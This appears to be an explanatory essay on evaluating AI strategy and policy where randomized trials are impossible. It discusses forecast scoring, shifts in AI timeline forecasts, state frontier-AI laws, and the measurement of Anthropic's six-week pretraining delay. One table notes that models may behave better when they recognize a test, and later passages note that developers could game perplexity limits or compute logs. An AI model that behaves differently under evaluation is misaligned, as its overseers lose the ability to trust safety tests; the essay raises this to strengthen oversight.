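The organizer writing for METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to consider in advance which results would make them act. For instance, a company could announce that it will restrict a model if a trial finds that access raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. Without such a rule, it could treat a null result as proof of safety and dismiss a positive one by saying the tasks were unrealistic.

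## How can AI strategy be judged where no trial is possible?

Trials can test some steps in an argument for an AI strategy, but seldom the last one, that the world will end up safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He thinks Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy".

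That record has no control, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The outcome that matters most, a catastrophe, hasn't happened and may happen only once. Rivals also react to whatever Anthropic does. Amodei expects their reaction to help, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in those practices. But he admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a poor deal to draw rivals into a race for safety and a race for capability at once, because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

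Anthropic could test a small part of this. In each hiring round, it could pick one of two safety practices at random and ask recruits who value both to mention only that one. After twenty rounds, it could check whether rivals had adopted more of the mentioned practices than the unmentioned ones. This would measure one helpful reaction, but not whether it outweighs the extra speed.

### How much can quiet years teach?

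Suppose one analyst thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and another thinks it is 1%. A catastrophe would double the odds in favour of the first analyst. A year without one would barely change those odds, multiplying them by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. Someone who began with even odds and then saw ten years without a catastrophe should favour the second analyst by only about 10 to 9.

To find out how long it would take to reach odds of 20 to 1, use logarithms, which turn the yearly multiplications into additions. If the true risk is 2%, the evidence gained in an average year is

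0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.003914

Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or 2.996, so the number of years is

2.996 / 0.003914 ≈ 765

If the true risk is 1%, it takes about 960 years. This also holds only if each year is independent and has the same risk, but AI changes every few months. And nobody would be left to update the estimate after a catastrophe that ended civilization.

Differences in risk are much easier to detect when they are larger or the events are more frequent. Telling a yearly risk of 10% from one of 1% takes about 21 years if the true risk is 10%. If a policy cut serious incidents from 20 a year to 10, analysts would need only about a year of data. Counting incidents therefore gives faster results, but using them to judge catastrophic risk requires assuming that a policy that reduces incidents also makes catastrophes less likely. That assumption may fail because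 small accidents and catastrophes may have different causes. For example, a rule that stops AI agents from deleting customers' files may do nothing to stop somebody from using a model to plan an attack.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters can put numbers on their beliefs and let others check them later. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

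Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but says *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

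She can't change the last term, and the squared gap is zero only if she states the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Hedging or exaggerating therefore worsens her expected score.

A proper scoring rule doesn't make rare events more informative. After ten years without an event, an analyst who forecast a 1% chance each year has an average score of 0.0001, and one who forecast 2% has 0.0004. The first analyst's lower score looks better, but the evidence favors that forecast by only about 10 to 9.

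### The branch that never happens

Scoring has a more basic limit when the forecast is about a policy. A strategy claim compares two risks:

effect of the policy = risk with the policy − risk without it

Only one of the two scenarios, a slowdown or no slowdown, will happen. In this invented example, both forecasters expect the same risk if the government slows AI development, but Ben suspects the risk would be lower without a slowdown, because slowing down would let less careful countries take the lead.

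| | Risk if the government slows AI | Risk if it does not | Effect of slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 10% | Halves the risk |
| Ben | 5% | 2% | More than doubles the risk |

If the government slows AI and no catastrophe follows, Anna and Ben both score 0.0025, although they disagree about whether the policy helps or harms. If the true risk with the slowdown was 5%, both forecasts were as accurate as possible, yet one of them was still wrong about whether the slowdown raised or lowered the risk. A long record of good scores on similar questions wouldn't help, because those scores would also cover only the policy that was chosen, not the alternative. In a randomized trial, some people get the policy and others don't, so researchers can estimate its effect and score forecasts of it.

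Asking for both forecasts also reintroduces selection bias. Governments are more likely to slow AI after alarming incidents. A forecaster who thinks slowing AI always helps could still reasonably give a risk of 8% if the government slows AI and 3% if it doesn't, because a slowdown would be a sign that things were going badly. Whoever writes the question should instead ask what the risk would be under each policy if a coin toss had chosen it.

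### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasts of AI progress avoid some of these problems, because many of them have clear outcomes within a few years. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters as a group gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts as a group gave 8.6%. AI models reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

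One bad miss proves little, since someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of fifty separate events should expect about one of them to happen. But the same people also gave low probabilities to the results that models later achieved on three benchmarks. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the trials with laboratory novices and experienced programmers, so shrinking every forecast by the same amount would correct one error and worsen the other.

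The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group publishes its forecasts with dates and explains each revision, which makes the forecasts unusually easy to check. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Later updates also forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI than employ the world's best researchers without it.

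| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median date for automated coding is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 |

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the large revision in the last row. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of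 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

If METR's estimate is right, that August forecast scores worse than 0.92. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If Anthropic was moving at only 1.3 times its old pace, the speed-up due to AI was well below 1.7, and the forecast scores better than 0.002. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. So the August forecast has no agreed score, even though it was precise, dated and public.

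The November forecast will be easier to check, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues urge companies to slow it substantially. If companies take the advice, the assumption will be false and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

### State laws as natural experiments

Sometimes events create a comparison that resembles a trial. If one state passes a law a year before its neighbour, researchers can use the neighbour as a control group for that year. American states have passed several laws on frontier AI with different starting dates, which may allow such comparisons. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) set out the main requirements.

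| State | In force from | What the law requires | Large developers it newly binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Nearly all |
| New York | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Few or none |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar rules, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Few or none |

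A minimum wage in California affects workers in California, but a company trains one frontier model and sells it in every state. The treated unit is therefore the developer, and California's law already bound nearly all the large ones in 2026. When New York's law starts, there will be almost no untreated developers left for it to bind. The New York and Illinois laws also start on the same day, so nobody will be able to separate their effects.

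Smaller developers are exempt from the main duties, because New York and California both set a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. But very few companies train frontier models. Suppose there are seven, and six are above the threshold. If the law has no effect, the seventh still has a one in seven chance of having the worst safety record. Even the most favourable result would therefore be weak evidence for the law. A synthetic control would also have too few companies to work with, since it needs to combine several untreated ones.

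The laws also change the data used to judge them. Suppose that after a law passes, the number of serious incidents falls from 40 a year to 30, while the share that companies report rises from 25% to 80%. The official count will rise from 10 to 24, and the law will seem to have made AI more dangerous. Auditors could help by checking companies' internal records for unreported incidents, ideally including records from before the law.

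Illinois could learn more from its audits by randomizing part of them. From 2028, auditors will examine each large developer every year. If they picked a random half of each company's safety commitments for closer examination, they could later compare how well the company had kept the two halves. Six companies with ten commitments each would provide 60 units instead of six. The comparison would show whether closer audits make companies keep their commitments, but not whether the commitments prevent catastrophes.

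Congress may replace the state laws with a single national standard. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees in the case of frontier AI. Whatever its merits for safety, this arrangement would help evaluators little, because stricter state laws would mostly bind the same companies. Differences between states are more useful for studying rules about how people use AI, such as whether pupils may use chatbots in class, because those rules can apply in one state but not another.

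### What did Anthropic's six-week delay achieve?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to other work, such as alignment.

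Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods in January than it could have in November. Six weeks may therefore be a large sacrifice for a company in a close race and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

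Nobody will be able to observe those two or three days. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved by more than a year between January and April, and the group's model had just failed to predict the speed-up METR reported. Comparisons between policies within the model may be more reliable than the estimated number of days, because an error in the model would probably affect all the policies similarly. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next ones. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing this, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Waiting 60 to 90 days, as Amodei suggests a law could require, would delay it by about two months.

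But the stated purpose of the delay was to let work on preventing risks catch up, not to postpone dangerous AI. Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies should slow down for this reason and that they must use the extra time well. The delay should therefore be judged by whether Anthropic's security and alignment improved more in those weeks than they would have otherwise. The delay is also hard to verify from outside. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway.

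Anthropic could have answered much of this by recording a few things in advance, as researchers do in a pre-analysis plan.

| Recorded before the delay | What it could show in January | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned date and size of the training run, lodged with outside evaluators | Whether the company really postponed it | A company could plan an early date in order to postpone it |
| Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | Whether that work slowed or just moved to another stage | Somebody has to classify every job |
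| Best pretraining loss so far | Whether models became better at predicting text | Omits later stages of training |
| How far hired intruders get towards the weights | Whether security improved | Depends on the intruders' skill |
| Rate of bad behaviour on a fixed, secret set of tests | Whether alignment improved | Models may behave better when they recognize a test |

Before the delay, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expected these numbers to shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace. If the company had published a forecast of how far they should move during its own delay, they could have served as a test.

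Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could log every job their chips run so that auditors can add up the totals. In their illustration, a company at full speed uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities, and a company that has slowed down uses 20%. They warn that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%, but a shift of a few percentage points, which may be all that a six-week delay produces, could go undetected.

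Pretraining loss is simpler to report. It measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures in November and proposed that developers agree on limits, crossing each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures also show competitors where OpenAI stands.

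Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches models to do things like write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and keep improving its models in that stage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For example, a developer could surely build a very capable model without the letter Z, which would presumably look worse at predicting ordinary text than its abilities warrant. They still prefer a limit on loss to letting companies argue in writing that a model is safe, because a number leaves less room for interpretation.

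Limits also need somebody independent to judge whether a company has crossed them. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic already has its own thresholds. In a review of the company's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Although the threshold already existed, informed people still disagreed about whether the models had crossed it.

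Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January. That commitment would be more credible if outsiders knew what "unsatisfactory" meant.

### How sure should a government be before it acts?

Governments that can't get strong evidence have to decide how much weak evidence is enough. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of acting with the cost:

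act if chance that the danger is real × harm the policy would prevent > cost of the policy

Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the danger is real. The rule is worth having if the chance that the danger is real is above 5%. A government that waited for 95% confidence would reject the rule even at 50%, when the expected benefit is ten times the cost.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that very high standards of evidence lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. It also points out that industries have used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry did around 1985. These precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but they don't show that AI regulation is overdue. By 1965 the US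 Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas people disagree about how strong the evidence on catastrophic AI risk is.

Under the simple rule, as with the Indian think tank, a tiny probability that nobody has measured can justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. Some policies could also increase the danger, as Ben fears a slowdown would. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for policies that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues' main recommendation fits this description. They want regulators to begin by making it easier to identify, study and debate AI risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more.

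Researchers who defend evidence-based policy want much the same. Rishi Bommasani and 19 others argued in *Science* in 2025 that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They recommend transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are now in California's law. The two sides differ more over expensive measures such as limits on training, where better reporting in future doesn't help a government decide what to do this year. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, establish what scientists agree on. That would help ministers who can't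 tell a fringe view from a common one, though a consensus can be wrong, as it was when economists agreed about textbooks.

*There is no randomising a technological revolution*, by Oli Hanney of the development research website VoxDev, asks economists to publish ideas about AI that they are 70–80% sure of, instead of waiting for the 90–95% they want before submitting a paper. A minister in a poor country who wants advice on AI can turn to lenders, AI companies, rival governments or consultants, all of whom have something to gain. The best advice may be that the country needn't borrow to build data centres and can wait for smaller, cheaper models. Hanney isn't sure this is right, but he sees nobody with a reason to say it. If economists wait until they are more certain, he argues, they leave the debate to technologists. He complains that poverty disappears by 2029 in both endings of the scenario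 *AI 2027*.

Rosenstein-Rodan and the early aid economists also offered informed speculation, and parts of it influenced budgets for decades before anyone checked them. Hanney's proposal would be safer if economists stated each idea as a prediction with a probability and a date. An economist who makes 40 predictions at 75% confidence should be right about 30 times. If she is right only 20 times, ministers will know to discount her advice. She would also have to predict events that don't depend on the minister's decision, because predictions about a policy the minister rejects can't be checked.

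Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they think people and organizations will determine how fast it affects everything else. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even that might not settle the disagreement, because Kapoor and colleagues could still be right about how slowly hospitals and ministries change. The two groups could agree now on what they expect to see in the year after AI matches the best human researchers, such as the share of office jobs that large firms will have automated.

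Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A government can benefit from it without knowing whose predictions about 2028 are right. For example, a hospital that can work without its computers is better prepared for both a power cut and an attack by AI. Parts of resilience can also be tested by experiment. A health ministry could randomly choose half its hospitals for extra training, then switch off the records system at every hospital for a day in a surprise drill and compare how many appointments each group has to cancel.
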